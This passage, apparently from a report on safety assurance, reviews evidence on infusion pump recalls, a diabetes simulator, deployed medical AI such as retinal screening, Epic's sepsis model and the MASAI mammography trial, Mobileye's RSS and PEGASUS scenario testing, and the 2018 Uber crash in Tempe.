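| February 2021 to March 2026 | General infusion pumps only | 90 | 46 |

Serious recalls rose from about three a year to about nine, even though the later count covers fewer types of pump. *A Hazard Analysis of Class I Recalls of Infusion Pumps* (Gao, Wen and colleagues, 2019) examined 70 Class I recalls from 2001 to 2017. The number peaked in 2013 and then declined gradually, but the later figures are so high that the decline doesn't look like an effect of the new guidance.

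The rise doesn't show that safety cases failed, either. Hospitals often keep pumps for ten years or more, so many of the recalled models may never have had a safety case. Several recalls in 2021 came from firms that repair pumps. The FDA also began inspecting every registered pump manufacturer in late 2011, and closer attention can uncover faults that would once have gone unnoticed. To separate these effects, somebody would have to compare pumps with and without safety cases, per year of use. The FDA said in 2014 that it did not intend to publish or tabulate the results of collecting the cases, and the submissions are largely confidential.

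Counts of adverse events are even less useful here. Manufacturers and hospitals filed 888,020 reports on general infusion pumps in 2022 but only 53,488 in 2025. The drop probably reflects what companies report, and when, more than how often pumps hurt people. About half of the reports since 2021 mention a crack, and about half record no symptoms in the patient.

Gao and colleagues found that the FDA had attributed 28 of the 70 recalls to device design, and a safety case ought to expose faults of that kind. Other faults arise after the design is finished. Chen describes a 2025 recall in which software for one version of Baxter's Spectrum pump was installed on another, making the flow rate inaccurate. The 2014 guidance already listed "incorrect version installed" among the causes of software hazards. Even if a manufacturer's safety case describes a good control for this, a technician can still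 load the wrong file years later.

### A simulator in place of animals

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they have to inject it or wear an insulin pump. Too little insulin damages the body over time, while too much can cause unconsciousness within hours. An automated system, often called an artificial pancreas, connects the pump to a glucose sensor under the skin and uses a controller that reads the sensor every few minutes and adjusts the flow. Like the opioid interlock, it is a closed loop, but it has to set the dose all day, while the interlock only has to stop the infusion when needed.

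Testing each new controller on animals would be slow. Researchers at the universities of Virginia and Padua therefore built a simulator of the human body's glucose system. In simplified form, it calculates

change in glucose = glucose from food + glucose from the liver − glucose used by the body − glucose lost in urine

The simulator used to test insulin controllers has 300 virtual patients, 100 each of adults, adolescents and children, who differ in traits such as weight and daily insulin dose. It also imitates the errors of real sensors and pumps. *Diabetes Technology* reports that simulating a day for one patient takes less than two seconds, so researchers can test a controller on all 300 for a simulated day in under ten minutes. They can also make a virtual patient skip a meal after a large dose of insulin, which would be unethical with a real patient.

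In 2008 the FDA accepted the simulator as a substitute for animal trials of these controllers, according to *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development*. A team with good simulator results could skip animal testing but still had to run trials in people. *Diabetes Technology* warns that good simulated performance doesn't guarantee good performance in patients, and recommends using the simulator to test extreme situations and rule out poor designs.

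The warning was justified because the 2008 and 2013 versions of the simulator ignored how insulin sensitivity changes during the day, as *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* explains. The same meal produced the same glucose curve at breakfast and at dinner, and no simulated patient had the early-morning rise in glucose that many real people have. A controller could have passed every simulated test and still handled breakfast badly. The 2017 version added these effects. Until then, human trials were there to catch such problems, so the simulator could be useful before it was complete.

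The FDA now accepts it for some preclinical studies of new insulins and glucose sensors, according to *In Silico Head-to-Head Comparison of Insulin Glargine 300 U/mL and Insulin Degludec*. Dozens of academic groups have used it, and *Efficient Closed Loop Simulation of Do-It-Yourself Artificial Pancreas Systems* applies it to controllers that patients wrote for their own use.

### From the trial to the bedroom

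The simulator's developers also brought a controller to market. A University of Virginia spin-off developed the algorithm behind Control-IQ, which the pump maker Tandem has sold since early 2020. Brown and colleagues tested it in 2019 on 168 people for six months. The usual measure is time in range, the share of the day a person's glucose stays between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre. It rose from 61% to 71% with the automated system, a gain of more than two hours a day, and stayed at 59% in the control group.

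The improvement carried over to commercial use. Breton and Kovatchev followed 9,010 customers for a year and found that their median time in range rose from 64% to 74%. Both researchers had helped develop the technology, and the analysis required a full year of data, which excluded people who stopped using it early. Even so, a gain of ten percentage points among thousands of ordinary users is among the clearest evidence that a safety-critical method kept its effect outside the laboratory.

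Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, an earlier product, shows why the users who gave up matter. It was the first system of this type on the American market and used a controller that the company had developed separately. In its main trial, which lasted three months, adults kept the automatic mode on for a median of 88% of the time and adolescents for 76%. Berget, Messer and colleagues followed 92 children and young adults at a clinic in Colorado. They used automatic mode for 66% of the time in the first month and 51% in the sixth, by which time 28 of the 92 had stopped using it. Users complained about the alarms, the frequent finger pricks to calibrate the sensor, and the time it took to keep the system working. At Stanford, Lal and colleagues found that 26 of 79 users had stopped within a year, mostly because of trouble with the sensor.

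At both clinics, about a third of users stopped using a controller that worked when it was on. The trial had given little indication of this, perhaps because its participants were volunteers who could call a research team and had to use the system for only three months. The 670G also left automatic mode in various situations, such as after a long period of high glucose, and required another finger prick before resuming.

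Later designs removed much of this work. Control-IQ used a factory-calibrated sensor and rarely handed control back to the user. The customers Breton and Kovatchev studied had the automation running for a median of 94% of the time, although that figure again excludes the people who had left. Medtronic's next system, the 780G, also left automatic mode less often. The companies made these systems easier to keep using mainly by improving the sensor and reducing interruptions, and they could not have learned to do this from a simulator of glucose and insulin.

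### When the parts come from different companies

Closed loops can succeed even when different companies make the parts. The Alaris interlock and the 670G each came from a single company, but Control-IQ runs on a Tandem pump with a Dexcom sensor. A regulator had specified what each company in the insulin industry must prove about its own part, whereas the opioid interlock had no such specification.

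Between 2018 and 2019 the FDA created separate device classes for glucose sensors, insulin pumps and controllers that are meant to work together. The maker of an "alternate controller enabled" pump has to show, among other things, that the pump communicates reliably with an outside controller and stays safe if the connection fails. The FDA cleared Tandem's Mobi pump in this class less than two weeks after receiving the application (FDA, 2023). Faults still occur, and Chen counts seven Class I recall events for pumps of this class.

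Under the general infusion pump guidance, by contrast, any device connected to the pump counts as part of the pump system, and the manufacturer should test every available configuration or justify testing only some. If the market had ten pumps, ten monitors and five supervisors, they would make 500 combinations. Under a scheme like the one for insulin, each of the 25 products would have to meet the requirements for its own class, with further checks on how the products connect.

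Combining devices from different makers also complicates liability. If a patient receiving opioids through such a system stops breathing, the pump maker can blame a late signal, the monitor maker can point out that its reading was correct, and the hospital that connected the two may be treated as the manufacturer of the combination. A pump maker therefore gains little by letting another company's device stop its pump. Tandem and Dexcom could divide responsibility by contract because each knew its partner, but the ASTM design was supposed to work with devices whose makers had never dealt with each other.

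The benefits of automated insulin delivery were also easier to see. A user's time in range improves within days, and a company can advertise the average improvement. Fatal opioid overdoses in hospital are rare, so a ward might use an interlock for years without knowing whether it had saved anyone, while the nurses would notice every false stop. The simulator also let developers skip an expensive step that the FDA would otherwise have required, whereas the pump safety case added a document for them to write.

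## Field studies and trials: medical AI after approval

Automated insulin delivery improved glucose control about as much among thousands of customers as in its trial. Researchers could check this fairly easily because the devices record glucose all day. Most medical AI products instead read an image or a patient's record and advise a nurse or doctor, and nobody automatically finds out whether the advice was right. Developers usually test these products on stored data that experts have already labeled. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) note in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* that nearly all AI devices on the American market came through the 510(k) pathway, which doesn't require a prospective test (one on new patients as they arrive). The first test under real conditions therefore often happens after hospitals have bought the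 product, if at all.

### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Diabetes can damage the retina and eventually cause blindness, which doctors can often prevent if they find the damage early. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020), Thailand had about 4.5 million patients with diabetes and 200 retinal specialists, and its health ministry aimed to screen 60% of the patients every year. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere, a process that could take up to ten weeks. Google had developed a neural network that recognised the disease in such photographs with more than 90% accuracy and could, in principle, give a result in under ten minutes.

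Google had already tried the network on Thai patients. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) compared it with human graders on 25,326 photographs from the country's screening programme. But all of them were "gradable", or clear enough to judge, so the comparison left out dark and blurred photographs.

Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, then observed and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics that were using the system. It rejected more than a fifth of the images. The designers had sensibly made it refuse any picture below a certain quality, since a guess about a bad picture could miss the disease. But the nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. They wasted time retaking or editing rejected pictures, and had to tell patients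 to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even when the nurses believed the eye was healthy. The system also had to upload every image, and several clinics had slow internet. One nurse said her clinic had screened only ten patients in the first two hours of the day.

The network could still be accurate on the images it accepted. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) measured its accuracy prospectively on 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020. Regional retina specialists also checked every image as a safety measure, and a panel of more highly trained specialists supplied the reference answers. The network caught 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, while the regional specialists caught 84.8%. Both correctly cleared about 95% of the other patients.

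The network's accuracy therefore generalised to the clinics, but the workflow around it caused trouble that would not have shown up in the accuracy figures alone. About 32% of the patients were referred, but this figure combines patients with signs of disease, patients with poor eyesight and patients whose pictures the system could not read. The study had no comparison group without the network, so it can't show whether the network led more people to receive treatment or keep their sight. Google was one of the study's two funders.

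Google continued the project, and the network is now in regular use. Google reports that the network has supported more than 600,000 screenings worldwide. In Thailand, a local company, Perceptra, has licensed it, and Google expects that partnership to support about a million screenings over ten years, at no out-of-pocket cost to patients. That is about 100,000 a year, less than 4% of the 2.7 million a year that the ministry's target implied in 2020.

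### Predicting sepsis

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs. Doctors can treat it, but they have to recognise it quickly. Epic Systems sells the patient-record software that more than half of American hospitals use. In 2018 it released a model that calculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score gets too high. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an area under the ROC curve of 0.76 to 0.83, which means that if you compared a random patient with sepsis to a random patient without it, the model would give the patient with sepsis a higher score about four times out of five.

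In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published an external validation of the model, using 38,455 stays at their own hospital. The area under the curve was only 0.63, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The model raised alerts in 18% of stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis, or 67%. A patient with an alert had a 12% chance of having sepsis, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Many of the patients who did have sepsis were already receiving treatment. Only 183 of the 6,971 stays with an alert involved a patient with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, so staff would have had to look into about 38 alerts to find one such patient.

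Much of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figure comes from how each side defined success. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. If a doctor suspects sepsis at two o'clock and orders antibiotics, the model's score rises because antibiotics are one of its inputs. An alert at a quarter past two then looks like a correct prediction, although it tells the doctor nothing new. The Michigan team excluded scores that came after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a definition of sepsis that was not clinically meaningful. This problem differs from distribution shift because it would also have occurred at a hospital identical to Epic's test sites.

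The Epic sepsis model's performance also depended on the hospital. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports outside results ranging from 0.47 to 0.83. In *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, Malcom reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, which are the hospitals that most need help with sepsis.

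Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a different type of model, addresses the earlier criticisms of the method and lets each hospital adjust the model to its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems, all of which had made this adjustment. The last row of the table combines two of the paper's figures.

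| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alert threshold that catches 60% of the sepsis cases studied | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Patients with an alert who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out because they began before the model had a usable score | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |
| Share of all sepsis cases caught in advance | 42% | 51% | 54% | 48% |

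The second version is clearly better. On the same visits, the first version had an area under the curve of 0.65 to 0.84, and only 7% to 14% of its alerts were correct at the same sensitivity. Epic's own figures for the second version, 0.83 to 0.86, are also consistent with the outside results this time.

The table also shows why each hospital needs its own test. If Michigan copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would catch well under 60% of the cases studied. MetroHealth has the best area under the curve but fewer correct alerts than Oregon, because sepsis is much rarer among its patients. The new model gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour until a blood count is available, which is too late to help nearly a third of Michigan's patients with sepsis.

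False alarms are still a burden. Staff would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each one that correctly predicts sepsis within the next 12 hours. The study did not measure whether the model saves lives.

By August 2025, four years after the Michigan result, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the old one. A hospital may have local reasons to keep the old model, and some hospitals got much better results from it than Michigan did. Still, hospitals were evidently adopting the new version or keeping the old one without waiting for good evidence on generalisation.

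### Recalls and missing evidence

External validations cover only a few products. To look more broadly, Lee and colleagues checked the FDA's recall database in November 2024 for 950 AI devices the agency had cleared. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of the devices, many of them more than once, for 182 recalls in total. Errors in diagnosis or measurement accounted for 109 of the recalls. About 43% of all the recalls occurred within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for 510(k) devices in general. After adjustment for manufacturer type, year and medical specialty, devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7).

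The count of 182 events overstates the strength of the evidence, because the sample is really 60 devices. Lee and colleagues counted each pairing of a recall number and a device as a separate event, and one fault can produce several such pairings.

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) analysed a slightly earlier list and at first found a similar pattern.

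| Clinical study of the device's performance | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| None | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| No information | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

The threefold difference shrank once the model accounted for other characteristics. For a typical radiology device without earlier safety reports, the model estimated a 3.7% chance of recall within a year with a clinical study and 4.9% without one, and the uncertainty around both figures was much larger than the difference between them. Devices with no information had an adjusted recall risk 1.39 times that of devices with a study, but the interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so there may be no real difference.

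Hardware probably explains part of the original difference. Manufacturers recalled 12.1% of products that combine software with a physical device, but only 2.1% of software-only products. A scanner with an AI feature can have a mechanical fault that no clinical study of the software would have found.

Recalls are also a poor measure of how well a device works. They count only faults that somebody noticed and the company acted on, so a device that misses two thirds of its cases may never appear in the recall database unless somebody runs a study like Michigan's. Lee and colleagues also could not include software updates not labelled as recalls. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early, but large companies may also sell more units and have more staff to track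 complaints.

One result from Ren and colleagues does fit the experience in Thailand. The most common problems reported for the recalled devices were in how people used them, affecting 12 of the 43. But these numbers are small, and manufacturers may sometimes describe a confusing product as misuse.

The evidence suggests that devices without clinical validation have more recalls, but it doesn't establish that a clinical study would have prevented them.

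### A randomised trial of breast screening

To find out whether an AI product improves care, researchers need to compare patients whose doctors use it with similar patients whose doctors don't. A reader study is cheaper and takes weeks rather than years. Radiologists read stored images with and without the AI, and researchers count the known cancers they find each way. This can show that the AI helps radiologists find more cancers.

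Radiologists in a reader study know that their answers will not affect a patient. The set usually contains far more cancers than a normal day's work, which may make them more alert. They might also rely on the AI more heavily after a year, or start to ignore it after too many false alarms. A reader study also can't show how many cancers a new way of working would miss in future patients. A randomised trial in an ordinary screening programme includes all of these effects. Because chance decides which patients get the AI, the two groups should be alike in everything else, including risks that nobody recorded.

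The MASAI trial in Sweden tested AI support for mammography, the X-ray screening of breasts for cancer. AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* described it in 2026 as the only randomised trial of AI-supported breast screening to have reported results. Normally, two radiologists read every mammogram. Lund University explains that in the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score that decided whether one or two radiologists read it, and also marked suspicious areas for them. The software was Transpara, so the trial directly tested a commercial product.

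The main outcome was the number of interval cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) defines these as breast cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Interval cancers are a good test of safety because they include those that both the radiologists and the software overlooked.

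HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) gives the results of a trial of 105,934 women, half of them screened with AI. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. This met the trial's goal of showing that AI-supported screening was not meaningfully worse. Radiologists also had 44% less reading to do, and epocrates reports that 98.5% of healthy women were correctly cleared in both groups.

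ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* states that the AI reduced cancer diagnoses in the years after screening by 12%. About 82 women in the AI group had interval cancers, compared with 93 in the other group. Chance alone would often produce a difference of 11 between groups of this size, so the trial is good evidence that the AI did not increase interval cancers, but weak evidence that it reduced them.

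AI support had a much larger effect on cancers found at screening. It raised the detection rate by 29%, according to Femtech Insider's *ScreenPoint Medical’s Breast AI Reduced Interval Cancers by 12% in Landmark Trial*, which draws on information from the manufacturer. Screening without AI found 73.8% of the cancers that eventually came to light in its group. These figures imply that screening found about 262 cancers without AI and 338 with it, which raises the share found to about 80%.

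AI-supported screening found about 76 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Some of the remaining extra cancers may be ones that ordinary screening would have found at the next round, in which case the AI gave those women an earlier diagnosis. Others may be slow-growing tumours that would never have caused trouble, and treating them would do more harm than good. The next rounds of screening can help distinguish these explanations, because earlier diagnosis should leave fewer cancers to find in the AI group.

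MASAI tested one product in one country's screening programme, and its results may not hold for other products or less experienced radiologists. For a hospital in a similar programme, though, the trial shows whether one radiologist with this software can safely replace two for most women, which accuracy data from stored images could not have shown.

### Getting AI into English hospitals

Products can take a long time to reach patients even when a health service wants them and has the money. In 2023 NHS England gave £21 million to 12 regional networks, covering 66 hospital trusts, to introduce AI that reads chest X-rays and CT scans. *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics* (Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues, 2025) studied ten of the networks through interviews with 51 people, 57 observed meetings and other activities, and 166 documents.

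| | Plan | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts signed | November 2023 | March, May and September 2024 in the three networks studied most closely |
| First use with patients | December 2023 | May 2024 at the earliest sites |
| Trusts using the AI | 66 | 24 by November 2024, 43 by June 2025 |

Eighteen months after the planned start, about a third of the trusts were still not using the AI. Each network received between four and nine bids, and some members of the selection panels felt unable to judge the technical documents. Losing bidders sometimes challenged the decision, in a few cases through legal action. The networks chose the product but could not sign contracts on behalf of their trusts. Poor accuracy does not appear among the main causes of the delay.

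The trusts then had to connect the software to their own imaging systems, which differed so much that engineers often repeated the work at each trust. Many trusts would not accept safety and data-protection forms in another trust's format, and some of the committees that had to approve them rarely met. The supplier usually trained a few "super users", who then taught their colleagues. Some senior doctors worried about who would be responsible if the AI missed a disease, and the training did not settle this. Progress was easier where a trust had a dedicated project manager, which probably costs less than developing a better algorithm.

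Because of these delays, the supplier may have replaced the version the panel assessed by the time a trust switches the software on. The programme required trusts to report data from before and after the launch, but seven networks had trouble supplying it quickly, partly because the data sat in several systems that did not connect. Ramsay and colleagues could not yet say whether the AI had improved care. *Implementation, Experiences, Impact, and Costs of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Diagnostics* (2025) sets out the plan for a second evaluation, which covers impact and costs.

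### Silent trials

Some NHS trusts ran the software in "shadow mode", also called a silent trial, before they let it affect patients. The system receives live data and produces output, but nobody acts on it. Researchers later compare the output with what happened to the patients.

A silent trial can catch many problems before they do harm. In the Thai clinics, it would have shown how many images were rejected and how long uploads took. At a hospital with Epic's model, it could help staff choose a suitable alert threshold and show how many alerts a nurse would get on each shift. Kwong and colleagues (2022) report on a model at a children's hospital in Toronto that predicted from ultrasound images which babies with swollen kidneys had an obstruction. Its area under the curve was 0.90 in development but fell to 0.50 in the silent trial, no better than guessing. The patients' ages and the format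 of the images had changed, among other things. After the team retrained the model, the figure rose to between 0.85 and 0.91.

A silent trial also prevents alerts from influencing the diagnoses they are tested against. A live alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and Wong and colleagues' definition of sepsis depended partly on those orders, so an alert could make a patient more likely to be counted as having sepsis. They found no change in the rate of sepsis after the new model went live, which makes a large distortion unlikely. They would have preferred to test both versions silently, but the hospitals already depended on the alerts for patient care, so they could only run the old version silently after the new one had replaced it. Silent trials are therefore much easier to run before a hospital starts to rely on a product.

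A silent trial can't show whether patients do better or how people respond to the output, so it would have missed the Thai nurses' attempts to edit rejected pictures. The evidence for silent trials consists mainly of cases like the one in Toronto, where a silent trial revealed a fault that earlier tests had missed. These cases justify a fairly cheap precaution, but they don't show how often a silent trial would change a hospital's decision.

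### Updates within agreed limits

A hospital may need to repeat these tests when the software changes. American rules normally require a manufacturer to make a new submission to the FDA before it changes a device in a way that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This suits a pump better than a model that its developers could improve every few months. A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA review certain future changes in advance. The plan has three parts:

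- a description of the changes the manufacturer intends to make;
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, with the results each update must achieve;
- an assessment of their benefits and risks.

If an update stays within the plan and passes the tests, the manufacturer can release it without a new submission. For example, the maker of an eye-screening system might plan to retrain it to accept darker photographs. The protocol could require a test on 2,000 new photographs from ordinary clinics and forbid the release if the system caught fewer than 90% of the serious cases. The plan could not cover turning the product into a test for a different disease, because that would change its intended use.

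In 2020, the FDA accepted a predetermined change control plan for AI software that guides heart ultrasound examinations. Congress gave the agency explicit authority over these plans in 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance for AI devices in December 2024. This shows that regulators and at least some companies can make the plans work. There seems to be no published comparison of devices with and without a plan, so the plans' effect on safety is unknown. The argument for them is still reasonable, because a manufacturer without one may leave a known weakness in place if it has to file a new submission for every improvement.

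The benefit depends on what the protocol tests. A manufacturer could meet an accuracy target on stored, readable images and still release an update that rejects even more photographs taken in a dim clinic. Also requiring a silent trial at a few hospitals would catch this, but would make each update slower and more expensive.

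## Crash investigations and fleet data from automated driving

American companies can put self-driving cars on the road without federal approval of the software, unlike makers of most AI diagnostic devices, who need FDA approval first. Some states require permits, but companies largely choose their own safety methods. The best evidence on those methods therefore comes after release, from crash investigations and many millions of miles of ordinary driving.

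### A following distance with a proof

Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance systems, wanted a safety method that did not depend on mileage. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) aimed for no more than one death per billion hours of driving. They estimated that demonstrating this on the road would take about 30 billion miles.

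Their alternative was Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules with a mathematical proof that a car following them will never cause a crash, as long as certain assumptions hold. Other vehicles can still hit the car, for example when it is boxed in on a motorway. The rules formalise common sense, such as not hitting the car in front, not cutting in recklessly and taking care where the view is blocked.

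The simplest rule sets the minimum distance to the car in front:

d_min = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max)

The symbols mean:

- v_r and v_f: the speeds of the rear car and the front car;
- ρ: the rear car's response time;
- a: the most the rear car might accelerate during that time;
- b_min: the least deceleration the rear car will achieve once it brakes;
- b_max: the greatest deceleration the front car might achieve.

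The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car needs to stop if it is accelerating when the front car brakes. The last term is the front car's stopping distance. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), the response time is half a second, a is 3 m/s² and b_max is 8 m/s².

| Distance in metres | Rear car brakes at 4 m/s² | Rear car brakes at 7 m/s² |
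|---|---|---|
| Travelled during the response time | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| Travelled while braking | 57.8 | 33.0 |
| Front car's stopping distance, subtracted | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| Minimum gap | 43.2 | 18.4 |

The proof works by induction. A car starts its journey at a safe distance. If the gap becomes too small, the car must brake by at least b_min after the response time, until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The formula guarantees no collision in the meantime, so each dangerous episode ends in a safe position, from which the next one starts. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirmed the result for driving in a straight line with a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a proof.

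### Why the pressure falls on the assumptions

At this speed, the 43-metre gap from the cautious braking figure gives the rear car 2.2 seconds, while the 18-metre gap from the optimistic figure gives it 0.9. Human drivers will often cut into the longer gap, and the car then has to drop back. If every car were 5 metres long and kept exactly the minimum gap, a lane would carry about 1,500 cars an hour with the cautious figure and 3,100 with the optimistic one. A company that sells rides therefore has a reason to prefer the optimistic figure, and it can adopt that figure without changing the proof, which is valid for both.

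If the software assumes braking of 7 m/s² but worn or wet brakes deliver only 4 m/s², a car that keeps the 18-metre gap could hit the car in front at a relative speed of about 13 metres per second (46 km/h).

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledged this tradeoff. If b_max were infinite, the car would have to treat every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still, and traffic could not flow. They wanted regulators to set the values.

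Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, examined what the formula for safe following distance requires in practice. The front car may stop unusually fast because it has better tyres or hits a fallen boulder. The rear car may stop slowly because it is going downhill, or because it is in a bend, where steering uses some of the tyres' grip. They also found that if the rear car brakes better than the front car, the original formula can give a distance at which the rear car would end up behind the front one but collide with it before both had stopped. They added a term for this case.

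With both cars at 25 metres per second, the required minimum gap ranged from 1.4 metres, when the rear car had excellent brakes and the front car had poor grip, to 727 metres, when the rear car was on ice and the front car was on a good surface. A car that always kept the worst-case gap would be useless on a dry summer day.

Koopman and colleagues suggested dividing driving conditions into many small regions, such as flat dry road or an icy hill, and proving safety separately in each. The car would estimate which region it was in and switch to a more cautious one when the estimate was uncertain. This seems a sensible reply to their own criticism, because engineers can test each region's worst case on a track. However, no proof removes the chance that the car has chosen the wrong region. Intel, which owned Mobileye and employed Weast, funded the work even though it criticized the company's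 own method.

Critics had objected that RSS was about avoiding blame rather than accidents. Mobileye's chief executive replied in *Paving the Way Toward Safer Roads for All* (Shashua, 2017) that the rules do require a car to avoid a crash when it can, even by crossing a solid line, provided it doesn't cause another. He also reported that RSS's assignment of responsibility matched common sense in all 37 scenarios of a federal study covering 99.4% of six million crashes. That supports the way RSS defines fault, but it doesn't show how many of those crashes a car using RSS would have prevented.

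### From RSS to an industry standard

Work on RSS did extend beyond its inventors. Koopman and colleagues report that Mobileye was running it in its own test fleet by 2019. Tom's Hardware's *IEEE to Develop Standard for AV Decision-Making Based on Mobileye RSS* reports that IEEE, an engineering association that publishes standards, then formed a group led by Weast, with RSS as the starting point. According to *Metrics and Assumptions in Safety Assurance* (2020), the other officers came from Waymo and Uber, and members also contributed competing models.

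The resulting standard, IEEE 2846, appeared in April 2022. It lists what a safety model must make assumptions about in common situations, such as how hard a vehicle ahead may brake or how fast a pedestrian may cross. But the presentation by IEEE (2022) gives the limits as symbols, so each company must supply the numbers. The industry standard thus adopted Mobileye's approach of stating assumptions openly, but it left the formula optional and the dispute over braking figures unresolved.

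It is hard to agree on how sharply a car should expect other vehicles to brake, or how fast it should expect pedestrians to move. The presentation cites a German rule that lets a car assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s². In the worked example, using this figure instead of 8 m/s² would add 5 metres to both gaps. For pedestrians, the group's review of research found top speeds from 1.8 m/s for walkers in a laboratory to 12.4 m/s for someone running across a junction, which is about Usain Bolt's top speed. A car that allowed for the higher speed at every parked van would hardly move.

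IEEE has since published guidance on choosing and checking such values. The standard does not cover errors in perception and prediction, so a car could follow it fully and still hit someone it had failed to recognise.

### PEGASUS and testing by scenario

Germany's PEGASUS project instead brought together carmakers, suppliers, certification bodies and research institutes to agree on what a car should be tested against. BASt, Germany's federal road research institute, puts the budget at €34.5 million, nearly half of it from the government. The example in Bosch's *PEGASUS-Schlussbericht* was a motorway pilot, which drives itself on motorways but can ask a human to take over.

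*Open Problems in Engineering and Quality Assurance of Safety Critical Machine Learning* (2018) explains the PEGASUS project's three levels of scenario. A functional scenario is a sentence, such as "a car cuts in from the right". A logical scenario adds parameters with ranges, perhaps a gap of 5 to 50 metres and a speed difference of up to 15 metres per second. A concrete scenario fixes every value, so engineers can run it in a simulator or on a track. The method, as *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) describes it, starts by extracting scenarios from traffic data and ends by comparing test results with the claims in a safety argument.

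Five parameters with 20 values each give 3.2 million concrete versions of one cut-in, so engineers have to pick the ones that matter. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues objected that developers could tune a car to pass the chosen scenarios, and that passing them was weak evidence that the car would handle similar ones. *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues, 2020) was more favorable to scenario-based testing, but it also listed assumptions for which the approach still needed evidence.

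The approach spread despite these doubts. ASAM (2021), an industry standards association, credits PEGASUS with fostering a common understanding of two file formats, one for scenarios and one for roads. ISO 34502, *Road vehicles* (2022), sets out scenario-based evaluation for motorways, and in 2025 ISO added a procedure for turning scenarios into test cases. In *New ISO 34504 provides guidance for safety assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2024), TNO, the Dutch research organisation that led work on another standard in the series, reports wide support in the car industry for scenario-based testing.

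The approach also entered European law. An EU regulation of 2022 sets out how authorities approve fully automated vehicles, and DGITM's *Safety demonstration for automated road transport* (2024), from the French transport ministry, treats scenarios as central to it. The EU's Joint Research Centre (JRC) has written guidance on generating them. PEGASUS was one of several projects working on scenarios, so it doesn't deserve all the credit, but few demonstrators in other industries have influenced standards and regulation so clearly. Nobody seems to have published results showing whether cars that do well in these tests crash less often.

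### Tempe, 2018: the brake that waited

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published a detailed reconstruction of the crash in 2019.

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her alternately as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and it discarded the data on her previous movements each time the classification changed, so it could not predict her path. It was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. With 1.2 seconds left, it calculated that a collision was imminent.

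The software then did nothing for one second, a delay Uber's engineers had added because false alarms were making the car brake hard. They expected the human operator to step in when the danger was real. After the delay, the software calculated that it could no longer avoid the crash, so it sounded a warning and began to slow the car only gently. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

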